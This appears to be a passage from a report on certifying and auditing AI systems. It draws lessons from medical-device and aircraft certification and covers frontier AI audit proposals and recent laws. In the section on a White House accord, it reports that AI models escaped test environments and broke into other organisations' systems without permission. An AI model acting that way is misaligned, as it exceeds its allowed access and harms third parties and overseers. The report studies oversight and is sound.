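Statisticians call this the rule of three. A test with no failures in 3,000 trials supports only the conclusion that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. Software with a failure rate just under that limit could still make almost 1,000 serious mistakes in a million applications. One failure in the 3,000 trials would raise the limit to about 0.16%. The 800,000-mile figure for driverless cars comes from the same calculation.

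The trials have to be independent, so 3,000 slightly different versions of the same 30 CVs would not count as 3,000 trials. The limit applies only to conditions like those in the test. If all the CVs came from office workers, the result is weak evidence about nurses. If only 100 came from disabled applicants, the limit for them is about 3%, even though the software made no mistakes.

### Certifying a failure rate

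Levy and Perl propose a certificate based on a system's measured failure rate. A public authority sets the highest acceptable failure rate, δ, and the range of conditions, ε, in which the system must meet it. The developer or an outside assessor then tests the system and calculates an upper limit on its failure rate. The system passes if that limit is no higher than δ. The testers don't need to see inside the model, and anyone who can run the system can repeat the test.

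One example is a car's emergency braking system, which has to recognise pedestrians. A statistical method called RoMA takes a photograph that the system classifies correctly and adds random disturbances, such as glare or the effect of a scratched lens. Each time, it records the system's confidence score for the most likely wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), or can be mathematically transformed to follow one, RoMA can estimate how often a wrong answer would score highest, even if none did in the sample. A second method, gRoMA, repeats this for many photographs, averages the results and adds a margin of error.

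The method is meant to get more information from each trial than a simple count of failures would give. But it relies on the scores following a bell curve, and rare failures lie at the far end of that curve, where a sample contains few or no observations. The scores can look normally distributed overall and still depart from the curve there. Levy and Perl acknowledge that scores from language models often fail the test for normality when the disturbances are typing errors, and that the formal guarantee then no longer holds.

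RoMA has done well in small experiments. On aviation networks of 300 neurons, its estimates were within 1% of the exact values and took less than 16 minutes, while the exact method needed hours. In one comparison with typing errors, it estimated that a language model would answer consistently 94.44% of the time, and the true figure was 94.61%. The 0.17-percentage-point difference is larger than a permitted failure rate of 0.1%, so this accuracy would not be enough to certify such a rate.

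For the braking system, Levy and Perl adopt aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours, but they report no measured results. Their own formula for the margin of error, Hoeffding's inequality, shows how difficult that target is. For 99% confidence, the number of photographs must be at least

n = ln(100) / (2δ²)

because the margin of error alone must not exceed δ. With δ at 1%, that is about 23,000 photographs. At 0.1% it is 2.3 million, whereas simple trials without a failure would need only about 4,600. At one in a billion it is 2.3 × 10¹⁸, which would take about 73,000 years at a million photographs a second. The method may therefore be practical for moderate failure rates, but not for the rate in the example.

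The certificate would also not cover deliberate attacks, fairness or conditions outside ε. Fairness is the main concern for software that ranks job applicants, so the provider would need other evidence of it.

Having a public authority set δ is useful even without RoMA. A regulator could publish a maximum failure rate and test conditions for emergency braking, then accept evidence from ordinary trials. Harmonised standards under the AI Act could include such figures. Otherwise, the provider chooses the threshold its own product has to meet.

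## What do medical devices and aircraft show about certification?

No company has yet had to certify a high-risk system under the AI Act, so nobody knows how well the procedure will catch dangerous products. Regulators have certified medical devices and aircraft for decades, and their records show how often approved products fail and how manufacturers have kept problems from certifiers.

### Two routes to market for medical devices

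The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Class I covers simple products such as tongue depressors, which usually need no formal testing. Class II covers moderate-risk devices such as powered wheelchairs, and Class III covers high-risk devices such as implantable pacemakers.

A Class III device needs premarket approval, which requires the manufacturer to give a reasonable assurance, through a clinical trial, that the device is safe and effective. Class II devices typically take an easier route called 510(k) clearance. The manufacturer only has to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, and laboratory tests and a technical description are often enough. For example, the maker of a new metal nail for broken shinbones can compare its strength with that of an existing nail, without trying it in patients.

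Clearing a device by comparing it with an older one saves a lot of repeated work, but the new device may inherit the older one's faults. Small differences can also add up. If each new version fails 5% more often than the last, which laboratory tests could easily miss, the twelfth successor fails about 80% more often than the original. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, recommended phasing out this route, known as 510(k) clearance. The FDA kept it. Between 2008 and 2017, the agency cleared an average of 2,825 devices a year this way, compared with 31 a year through premarket approval.

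### What recall studies can show

Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, followed all of these devices until the end of 2019.

| | 510(k) clearance | Premarket approval |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 28,246 | 310 |
| Devices with at least one recall | 3,012 (10.7%) | 84 (27.1%) |
| Devices with a recall of the most serious kind | 216 (0.8%) | 16 (5.2%) |
| Estimated chance of a recall within nine years | 12.6% | 32.0% |

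At any given time after release, a device with premarket approval was 2.7 times as likely to have its first recall as a device with 510(k) clearance. For the most serious recalls, it was 7.3 times as likely.

Earlier studies had mostly reached the opposite conclusion. About 99% of devices take the 510(k) route, so one study's finding that 71% of high-risk recalls involved 510(k) devices does not show that the route is riskier. Dubin and colleagues suspect that some researchers also counted each later modification of an approved device as a new device, which would make recalls of approved devices look much rarer than they are.

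The FDA requires premarket approval for the riskiest devices, which have more faults to find, and it often monitors them more closely after release. The comparison therefore doesn't show that premarket approval makes devices more dangerous. To measure the benefit of the stricter review, researchers would have to compare similar devices that took different routes, but the FDA's classes largely prevent this. Likewise, if AI systems in a strict tier have more incidents than those in a light one, that alone won't show that the strict tier has failed.

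Recalls are also an imperfect measure of harm. Bayer's Essure sterilisation implant raised major safety concerns, but the company withdrew it without a formal recall. Dubin and colleagues also point to a metal hip implant from DePuy that did much more damage to public health than a surgical stapler whose recall was rated more serious.

### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

Nearly all AI-enabled devices reach the US market through 510(k) clearance, many with little or no clinical testing. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 of these devices to FDA recall records and found that 60 (6.3%) were involved in a total of 182 recall events. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of the events.

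That share is lower than the 11.4% that *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* reports for 510(k) devices outside plastic surgery, but many AI devices are too new for a fair comparison. About 43% of the recall events came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. The devices' age may also explain part of this difference, since a device cleared in 2023 could not yet have had a recall in its fifth year.

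The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7) for devices without reported clinical validation, after Lee and colleagues adjusted for company type, medical specialty and whether clearance came before 2020. The odds were 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. Another possible explanation is that these companies sell more units, so a fault is more likely to be found.

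A follow-up study of 903 AI devices makes the link between clinical testing and recalls look less certain. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found recalls for 2.6% of devices with a clinical performance study, 7.8% of those without one, and 7.2% of those whose public documents didn't say. But after adjustment for other features, missing information was associated with only about a 39% higher risk of recall, and the plausible range ran from a 16% reduction to more than a tripling. The recall rate was 12.1% for devices that combine software with hardware and 2.1% for software alone, so some of these recalls may have had nothing to do with AI.

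Ren and colleagues also found reports of use-related problems for 12 of the 43 recalled devices. This category includes people using a device in ways the manufacturer did not expect. A pre-release trial can miss such problems if the trial hospital follows the instructions more carefully than later customers do.

The two studies give a reason to demand clinical evidence but do not prove that such evidence prevents recalls, because a careful company may both run a trial and build a better product. Lee and colleagues suggest that the FDA could issue clearances that lapse unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data. This would suit AI devices well, since much of the evidence about them comes from use.

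### Approving changes in advance

Manufacturers can submit a predetermined change control plan to the FDA with their original application, and then make the changes it covers without applying again, as Ropes & Gray (2024) explain. These plans address a common objection to certification, which is that it discourages software updates. If every significant update needs a new application, a company may leave a known weakness in place to avoid the paperwork. The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024, and the current version is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

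According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan has three parts: a description of the planned changes, the company's method for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. Suppose a company sells software that detects bleeding in brain scans. Its plan might allow it to retrain the software on images from new scanners, provided that the new version finds at least 95% of bleeds in a set of scans not used in training and raises no more false alarms than before. Teaching the software to detect tumours would fall outside the plan and need a new application.

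The FDA's approach is stricter than the AI Act's similar exception for changes specified in advance, because the FDA reviews the plan for those changes, whereas the AI Act's internal control procedure doesn't require anyone outside the company to review it.

Even with an approved plan, the company tests each update itself. If it reuses the same scans for each update, it may gradually tune the software to them, and the test results will overstate how well the software works in hospitals. A good plan therefore needs fresh test data as well as a pass mark.

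### What the certifier of PIP implants did not check

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with industrial-grade silicone instead of the gel it had declared. More than 400,000 women in 68 countries received PIP implants before they came off the market in 2010, according to FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit* (2015).

The implants had passed a conformity assessment. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports that TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified PIP's quality management system and the design dossier for the implants. TÜV did not test the finished implants. It said its task was only to inspect the manufacturing process, according to Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015).

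EU law largely supported this view of the job. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or look through a manufacturer's business records. But if there is evidence that a device may not comply, they must take all necessary steps to meet their obligations. Mezher (2017) notes in *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies* that the court did not decide whether TÜV was liable.

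A French civil court ordered TÜV to compensate 1,700 women in 2013, but an appeals court reversed the decision in 2015. In October 2018 France's highest court found that TÜV should have investigated further, because TÜV had said it checked PIP's records of raw materials. According to Jones Day's *French Supreme Court* (2019), an investigation might have shown that PIP bought far too little of the approved gel for the number of implants it sold.

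Such a check takes only simple arithmetic. If a company sells 100,000 implants with 300 grams of gel in each, it needs 30 tonnes of gel. If its invoices show only 10 tonnes, the other 20 came from somewhere else.

The cases then went to the Paris Court of Appeal, which in 2021 cleared TÜV of liability to many of the plaintiffs, including all who had received their implants before September 2006, according to TÜV Rheinland's *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal* (2021). The criminal courts had meanwhile treated TÜV as a victim of PIP's fraud, as TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* notes. The two findings are compatible because a company can deceive an inspector who had the means to notice the fraud.

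### How aircraft certification ties checks to severity

Aircraft regulators check finished products. *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021), a report for the US Congress, describes three certificates that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires. A type certificate confirms that a design meets the safety standards. A production certificate confirms that the factory can reproduce the design reliably. Every aircraft also needs its own airworthiness certificate, which confirms that the aircraft matches the approved design.

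The standards rise with the size and use of the aircraft. Planes with 20 or more seats, or a take-off weight above 19,000 pounds, must meet the strictest standards. Small recreational planes can follow standards agreed within the industry, and the lightest need no certificate.

Within an airliner, the requirements for each system depend on what would happen if it failed. FAA guidance uses a scale like this:

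| Worst effect of the failure | Acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Major: a much heavier workload for the crew, or minor injuries | Up to about 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Up to about 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Up to about 1 in 1 billion |

Nobody can confirm the last figure by test flights alone, because by the rule of three that would take about three billion hours without a failure. Engineers instead calculate the probability from the failure rates of the parts. Suppose a sensor fails once in 100,000 hours. If the aircraft needs only one of two such sensors, and they fail independently, the chance of losing both in the same hour is one in 10 billion. A system that relies on one sensor is 100,000 times as likely to fail. That rate could be acceptable for a major failure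 but not for a catastrophic one.

Software doesn't wear out, so engineers can't give it a failure rate in the same way. The standards instead require more rigorous development and testing as the possible consequences get worse. In either case, a manufacturer that underestimates the consequences faces less demanding checks.

### Delegating checks to the manufacturer

The FAA delegates many of these checks to manufacturers' employees, who act on its behalf. In 2021 its certification service had about 1,350 staff for some 1,600 manufacturers, and the Seattle office that mainly oversaw Boeing had about 40. Thirteen manufacturers had authority to carry out type certification of their own products. The FAA argues that delegating routine work lets it concentrate on new technology and the most safety-critical questions.

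These employees are legally independent of the company when they act for the FAA, but the company still pays them. In a 2016 survey at Boeing, almost 40% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure.

Doing all the work inside the agency would not have removed the pressure. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes a dispute over whether debris from a broken engine could cut the MAX's rudder cable. FAA managers accepted the design over the objections of at least 18 FAA officials, 13 of them technical experts.

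### How the 737 MAX avoided closer scrutiny

Boeing received its first type certificate for the 737 in 1967. The MAX was the twelfth model derived from that design. The FAA gave each derived model an amended certificate rather than requiring a completely new certification, which lets the agency concentrate on what has changed.

The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which affected how its nose moved up and down. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down in certain rare conditions. MCAS read the aircraft's angle to the airflow from only one of the two sensors. If that sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS pushed the nose down, then pushed it down again five seconds after the pilots corrected it.

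Boeing had a commercial reason to make MCAS look like a small change. House investigators found a warning in a company email that if Boeing emphasised MCAS as a new function, "there may be greater certification and training impact". From 2013 the company described it as an addition to an existing system, according to Fierce Electronics' *Boeing allowed “culture of concealment” in 737 MAX design, report says*. Boeing also didn't classify MCAS as safety-critical, a classification that would have brought closer FAA scrutiny, as AirInsight reports. It expected pilots to deal with any malfunction, although most did not know MCAS existed.

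In March 2016 Boeing redesigned MCAS, extending it to low speeds. Six months later, the FAA delegated to Boeing the certification of the flight control computer, including the MCAS logic. The MAX received its amended certificate in March 2017. A government audit later found that the FAA did not see full details of how MCAS worked until January 2019.

By then, a MAX operating as Lion Air flight 610 had crashed into the sea off Indonesia. The crash, in October 2018, killed all 189 people on board. Elias reports that the FAA then estimated a risk of 2.68 deaths per million flight hours, about 27 times its limit for airliners. It expected about 15 crashes over the life of the fleet if the software was not fixed. The FAA nevertheless ordered only a change in pilots' procedures, which it thought would contain the risk until July 2019. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in much the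 same way and killed 157 people. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after China and the EU had done so, and the grounding lasted 20 months.

A committee of experts appointed by the US transport secretary concluded that requiring a completely new type certificate would not have led to more scrutiny or a safer aircraft. The House committee was harsher, concluding that a system is fundamentally flawed if an aircraft can comply with it and still crash twice. The experts are probably right that more paperwork would not have helped if the FAA had still received an incomplete account of MCAS. But the lighter procedure also gave Boeing a reason to give an incomplete account, because it could avoid cost and delay by presenting MCAS as part of an existing system.

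### The 2020 reform

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers of airliners must now tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including any software needed to make an aircraft handle acceptably, and keep that information current. A significant change to an existing design requires an assessment of the whole system's safety, with realistic assumptions about how fast pilots react. The FAA may not delegate this assessment until it has itself checked the assumptions about human behaviour.

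The Act also requires the FAA to approve each employee who will act on its behalf, and prohibits supervisors from harassing or threatening these employees. The FAA's *Certification Reform Efforts*, last updated in March 2025, adds that companies seeking to amend a certificate must list all known new systems and changes in a single document at the start. Independent experts now also review more projects.

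These rules quite directly address how Boeing presented MCAS, but enforcement is their weak point. The maximum fine for failing to disclose safety-critical information is $1 million per violation, whereas Boeing agreed in 2021 to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA. The FAA's account also lists new procedures but gives no evidence so far that they catch more faults.

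### Which lessons apply to AI?

The methods used for medical devices work best for AI with a single purpose. Software that ranks job applicants, for example, could have a change plan that sets one pass mark for accuracy and another for differences between groups. The methods work less well for a general-purpose model, because no trial can cover everything that people will ask it to do.

Aviation's safety calculations are harder to apply to AI. They depend on known failure rates and on parts that fail independently, and AI developers usually have neither. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in 100 attempts, and a second model that checks its answers misses one dangerous answer in 100. If their mistakes were independent, a dangerous answer would get through once in 10,000 attempts. But two models trained on similar data may well make the same mistakes, and an attacker will look for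 requests that fool both. Proposals to regulate the most capable models like aircraft therefore can't yet rely on a failure probability such as one in a billion.

Speed is another difference. Boeing applied to certify the MAX in 2012 and waited about five years, while leading AI companies release several models a year. A change plan helps with updates the company can describe in advance, such as a correction to how a model handles medical questions. It helps much less with a new generation, which may have abilities its developers did not predict. On the other hand, a company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it from every user at once, which nobody can do with an implant.

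The lessons about incentives apply to AI with little adjustment. If a regulator examines "updates" less closely than new models, developers will call new models updates, much as Boeing presented MCAS as part of an older system. The regulator could reduce the label's importance by requiring full testing whenever added training compute or a measured ability passes a fixed limit. It could also check every few versions against a fixed standard instead of the previous version, so that small declines in safety don't add up unnoticed.

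An AI regulator will probably have to rely on developers' own staff for some checks, since few outsiders know the models well. Those employees would need a way to report directly to the regulator and protection from their managers. The regulator would also need records that the company can't easily tailor to the inspection. For instance, it could compare a developer's stated training compute with its bills for chips, cloud services and electricity, as an inspector at PIP could have compared gel purchases with implant sales.

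## What does an independent audit of an AI developer examine?

An auditor can compare a developer's claims with its electricity bills. The conclusions the auditor can draw depend on the question the audit is meant to answer, and people who call for "AI audits" often have different questions in mind.

### Compliance, adequacy and safety

An audit can examine whether a company followed its own safety policy (compliance), whether that policy is good enough (adequacy), or whether the model is safe enough to use (safety). An auditor can settle most compliance questions from records and interviews. To judge adequacy, the auditor needs something outside the company to compare the policy with, such as a law or a technical standard. Judging safety requires tests of the model and its safeguards, and someone also has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

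Suppose a developer promises to test each new model by having novices simulate the steps of a biological attack, and to add safeguards if the model raises their success rate by more than 20 percentage points. In the test, 10 of 50 people succeed without the model and 19 of 50 succeed with it. The difference is 18 points, so the developer releases the model without the extra safeguards.

The company has complied with its policy. But with so few participants, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 35 points, so the true effect could easily exceed the company's own limit of 20 points. An auditor assessing adequacy would ask for a larger trial, and would probably also ask why the limit is not 5 points. To judge safety, the auditor would need to know how the model performs with better tools and how well the company's other defences work.

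A clean compliance result is weak evidence of safety because a company can usually pass whether or not its model is dangerous. In an invented example, one model in ten is dangerous, and 90% of companies with a dangerous model pass a compliance audit, against 95% of the others. A pass then lowers the probability that a model is dangerous from 10% to about 9.5%. If the auditor tested the model directly, and only 30% of dangerous models passed but still 95% of the others, a pass would lower it to 3.4%. The compliance pass rates in this example are plausible when companies write the policies themselves.

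Compliance still matters because a good policy protects nobody if staff ignore it. A failed compliance audit is also more informative here than a passed one. With the same numbers, it raises the estimated probability that the model is dangerous from 10% to 18%.

### A proposal to audit the whole company

The most detailed plan for such audits is *Frontier AI Auditing*, which Miles Brundage and more than 40 co-authors published in January 2026. It covers companies whose general-purpose systems are no more than a year behind the best. This test avoids the problems of a fixed compute threshold, but someone has to judge how far behind each company is. Auditors would compare a company's practices with its own policies, the law and the best practice in the industry, so they would assess adequacy as well as compliance.

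The audits would cover four kinds of risk:

- deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks
- unintended behaviour, such as false medical information
- theft of models or user data
- social effects, such as addiction to AI

Under the proposal, auditors would examine a company's digital systems, computing hardware and governance together, because a test of one model can miss dangers elsewhere in the company. For example, a model might refuse every dangerous request in testing, but if its weights are on a badly protected server, a thief could copy them and remove the safeguards. A model that the company uses only internally can also cause harm.

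Auditors would therefore need information that the public doesn't get, including the model's internals, details of its training, records of how the company divides its computing power, and interviews with staff. How much they see would depend on the scope of the audit and how confident its conclusions need to be. To protect secrets, a company could show the most sensitive material to a few members of the audit team on its own premises. *Frontier AI Auditing* also suggests having an AI system summarise material that the company can't share, though the auditor would then need a way to check the summary.

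An audit of a fast-changing system can go out of date within days. Under the proposal, each finding would include the conditions under which it holds, and would lapse when they are no longer met. Auditors would examine slow-changing matters such as governance at intervals, do extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident, and monitor the behaviour of running systems automatically.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

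Two auditors can reach the same conclusion on very different evidence. The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) tell readers how much confidence an audit supports.

| Level | Evidence | What the auditor can conclude | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely what the company provides | Mainly how a particular system behaves | Yes, it matches the best current practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, with less reliance on the company's statements | Also how well the company manages risk as a whole | A near-term goal |
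| AAL-3 | Checks across the relevant systems and processes, with fewer assumptions | The same with more confidence, but without ruling out serious deception | No |
| AAL-4 | Evidence that doesn't depend on the company's honesty | That the company has not deceived the auditor about anything significant | No |

Suppose a developer says its safeguard against questions about biological weapons is on for every customer. An AAL-1 auditor might test the version the developer supplies, find that the safeguard works, and assume that customers get the same version. An AAL-2 auditor could also read internal records and talk to engineers, and might learn that the safeguard is off for some business customers. An AAL-4 auditor would have to establish that the records are genuine and that the developer isn't secretly running another version.

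The levels indicate how far to trust an audit's findings, not how safe the model is. An AAL-2 audit can conclude that a model is dangerous, so a company that advertises "AAL-2" hasn't told buyers what the audit found.

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends AAL-1 as the baseline for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art. Some audits already reach AAL-1, so companies can adopt it without waiting for new methods. That also makes it a modest requirement, and an AAL-1 audit can miss dangers outside the system under test, such as weak security or risky internal use. Those dangers are greatest at the leading companies, which is a good reason to require more of them. The paper also supports pilots of AAL-3 and later AAL-4, but nobody can yet carry out such audits, so companies could not comply with a law that required them today.

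### Illinois's yearly audit

Illinois was the first US state to require outside audits of AI models, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The bill, SB 315, passed the Senate 52–5 and the House 110–0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and the governor signed it on 6 July 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. New York's legislature had passed a similar audit requirement in its RAISE Act but later removed it, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

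Large frontier developers, those with over $500 million in yearly revenue, must hire an auditor every year starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later.

Under the text that the Illinois General Assembly enacted, the auditor checks compliance with Section 10 of the Act. This section requires the company to:

- publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year
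- publish and justify any material change to the framework within 30 days
- publish a report with each new frontier model, including a summary of its catastrophic risks
- send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use
- make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk

The framework must explain how the company identifies and responds to incidents, and the auditor can check whether staff followed that procedure. The auditor doesn't have to check whether the company reported incidents within 72 hours, because that duty is in another section.

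An independent audit of an AI developer mainly examines compliance. The NYU Stern Center says that the audit verifies whether a developer follows its own framework, but doesn't evaluate the model's capabilities or whether its safeguards are adequate. Cooley interprets the audit more broadly, telling clients that AI audits involve verifying that their measures against risk work. The Act's wording fits the narrower reading better, since the auditor has to report whether the company "substantially complied".

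An ambitious auditor could also examine whether a company's controls work, as well as whether they exist. The report must include a detailed assessment of the company's "internal controls", and DLA Piper points out that the Act doesn't define the term. The ban on false statements also makes some safety questions part of the audit. If a company tells the public that its model can't help with a biological attack and its own tests show otherwise, the auditor should report a breach, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time.

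### Access, publication and penalties in Illinois

The auditor may see "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the company has published under the Act. The company may forbid notes and copies, or require the auditor to read the material on its premises. The Act doesn't mention tests of the model or interviews with staff. A company could argue that neither counts as "materials", so a careful auditor will ask for both in the contract.

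This also makes an Illinois audit hard to place on the AAL scale. AAL-1 starts with how a system behaves, but an Illinois auditor could in principle finish the work without running a model.

The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, which may affect what the auditor reports.

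The report must include the auditor's conclusions on compliance, describe any material deviations, recommend improvements where needed, and explain the auditor's methods. Within 30 days of receiving it, the company publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. It may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security or public safety, but generally has to say what kind of information it removed and why. It keeps the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years.

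DLA Piper notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the full report. The legislature may have expected officials to obtain some copies anyway, because the Act exempts any unredacted report they hold from public-records requests. A clear right of access would have been better, because officials who see only the redacted version can't tell whether the company removed trade secrets or information that would embarrass it.

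The penalty section of the Illinois General Assembly's text lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Violations include failing to have the audit and failing to follow the company's own framework. A $3 million penalty is 0.6% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. Private citizens can't sue under the Act, and a bad audit doesn't block a release.

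Publicity and lawsuits may therefore matter more than the fines. Cooley warns that audit findings could become evidence in investigations and litigation. In the liability formula, that would raise q, the chance that victims sue successfully. This is one of the better arguments for the audits, though companies have reason to dislike it.

A more serious weakness is that a company can make the audit easier to pass by keeping its promises vague. The NYU Stern Center quotes a typical example from existing frameworks: "we may also solicit external expert input". An auditor can't find a breach of that sentence whatever the company does. The Act lists ten topics that a framework must cover but leaves the content to the developer, so a company that sets itself strict rules runs a greater risk of a fine than one that sets lax rules. Companies have to publish and justify material changes, so outsiders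 can at least see when one weakens its promises. The Center wants other states to set standards for what an adequate framework contains. Audits in those states would then also examine whether the framework is adequate.

### California regulates the auditors

On 9 September 2026, California enacted two laws that regulate auditors but do not require developers to hire one.

| | SB 813 | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
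| Who is covered | Auditors that want official designation as an independent verification organisation (IVO) | Anyone who audits AI controls that are necessary for compliance with state law |
| What the state does | Sets criteria for expertise, methods and independence, and designates those that qualify | Keeps a public register and receives reports of misconduct |
| Deadline | Criteria by 1 January 2028 | Register by 1 January 2029 |
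| Compulsory for auditors? | No | Yes, unregistered auditors may not offer or carry out these audits |

GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) defines an IVO as an auditor with demonstrated expertise in assessing an AI system's risks and choosing how to measure them. Applicants must tell California's Government Operations Agency which benchmarks and methods they propose to use. The agency develops its criteria with working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It must also set procedures for suspending or ending a designation, for example after conflicts of interest or false statements in an audit report.

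SB 813 therefore concerns people who could answer the safety question, while AB 1405 concerns compliance with state law. Under the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor registers by giving its contact details, the standards it applies and the basis for any claims about the accuracy of its methods. The agency doesn't have to test the auditor's competence first, so registration is weaker evidence of competence than a professional licence. The agency can remove an auditor that breaks the rules, after giving it a chance to correct the problem. Licensed accountants can meet several of the requirements by following their profession's standards.

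AB 1405 improves on the Illinois law in one respect. It requires the audit report to identify any matters within the audit's scope that the auditor didn't assess, and to describe any material gaps in the evidence or access. Illinois requires the auditor to describe the information it reviewed, but not the information it asked for and didn't get.

The enacted version of SB 813 contains none of the much bolder provisions proposed in earlier versions. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that the original bill would have had private bodies certify AI models. If a certified model then injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. A later draft would have created a state commission to publish two sets of standards, one for meeting legal requirements and one for safety well beyond them, according to a California Assembly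 analysis.

Under the law, an audit carried out to an identified standard is now "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit. A developer can show a court that it passed, and the victim can reply that the audit missed the fault. This rule is better than the original presumption as long as nobody knows how reliable the audits are. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the remaining framework voluntary and flexible. Its use will depend on whether customers, insurers or other states ask for an IVO's opinion.

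### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary agreement. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should ensure that models don't break into computer systems.
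2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company fixes the problems they find.

Recent incidents prompted the point about breaking into systems. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed testing incidents.

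The accord requires more of the outside auditor than Illinois does, because a control can follow company policy and still not work. The fourth layer also lets the auditor report to someone other than the managers whose work it examined. Some proposals go further and would place outside evaluators inside the companies.

But the accord creates no legal duties, so for now a company can drop this audit without a penalty, even though it addresses the better question. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to set standards, and they accepted in the text that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

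### Do the standards and auditors exist?

NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, told Illinois legislators in May 2026 that the audits were impossible. The Act requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but NetChoice's *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) argues that no such standards exist for the safety of frontier models and that no one licenses or certifies auditors for this work. Companies would therefore have to hire "non-existent auditors" or risk a fine of up to $3 million. NetChoice asked the legislature to remove the audit requirement, or to first study whether audits were feasible and delay them until the foundations were in place.

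The NYU Stern Center replies that companies and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and that the law will encourage people to develop the expertise and methods. It adds that the audit is modest, since checking a company against its own framework doesn't require agreement on how to measure safety.

The second reply is stronger. For a compliance audit, the framework and the Act supply most of the criteria, and auditors in other fields routinely check whether a company did what it said. Some of NetChoice's examples are also wrong. For instance, it objects to a ban on releasing models that pose an "unreasonable catastrophic risk", but the Act's operative sections contain no such ban. NetChoice is right that the Act leaves "meaningful human oversight" undefined and that nobody has settled how much evidence is enough. If a company released 20 model versions in a year, one auditor might check the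 records of three and another all 20, and both could claim to follow good practice.

The objection is stronger against safety audits. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) makes a similar point about a proposed federal framework, whose severe-risk evaluations and outside audits would rely on methods and certified assessors that don't exist yet. The institute expects both to take several years to develop.

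Legal demand may not create standards and auditors in time. The EU's AI Act did lead to a first standard, but that took more than three years, and the EU meanwhile postponed the rules that depended on it. Illinois has allowed about 18 months and hasn't told anyone to write a standard. The NYU Stern Center suggests that the state's emergency management agency could issue non-binding guidance on what an adequate audit involves. California's criteria for IVOs could also help, but they are due on 1 January 2028, the day the Illinois audits begin.

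Waiting to require audits is also a problem, because few firms will train auditors for work that nobody has to buy. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for the number of auditors to grow quickly, but warns that audits could become a box-ticking exercise. It proposes an accreditation programme with several grades, and a body that would apply government-approved standards and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Illinois could start its compliance audits on time without either, if the first reports state what the auditors checked and what they could not see. An audit that claimed to show a model was safe would need much more than these reports.

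## Do auditors paid by the company report what they find?

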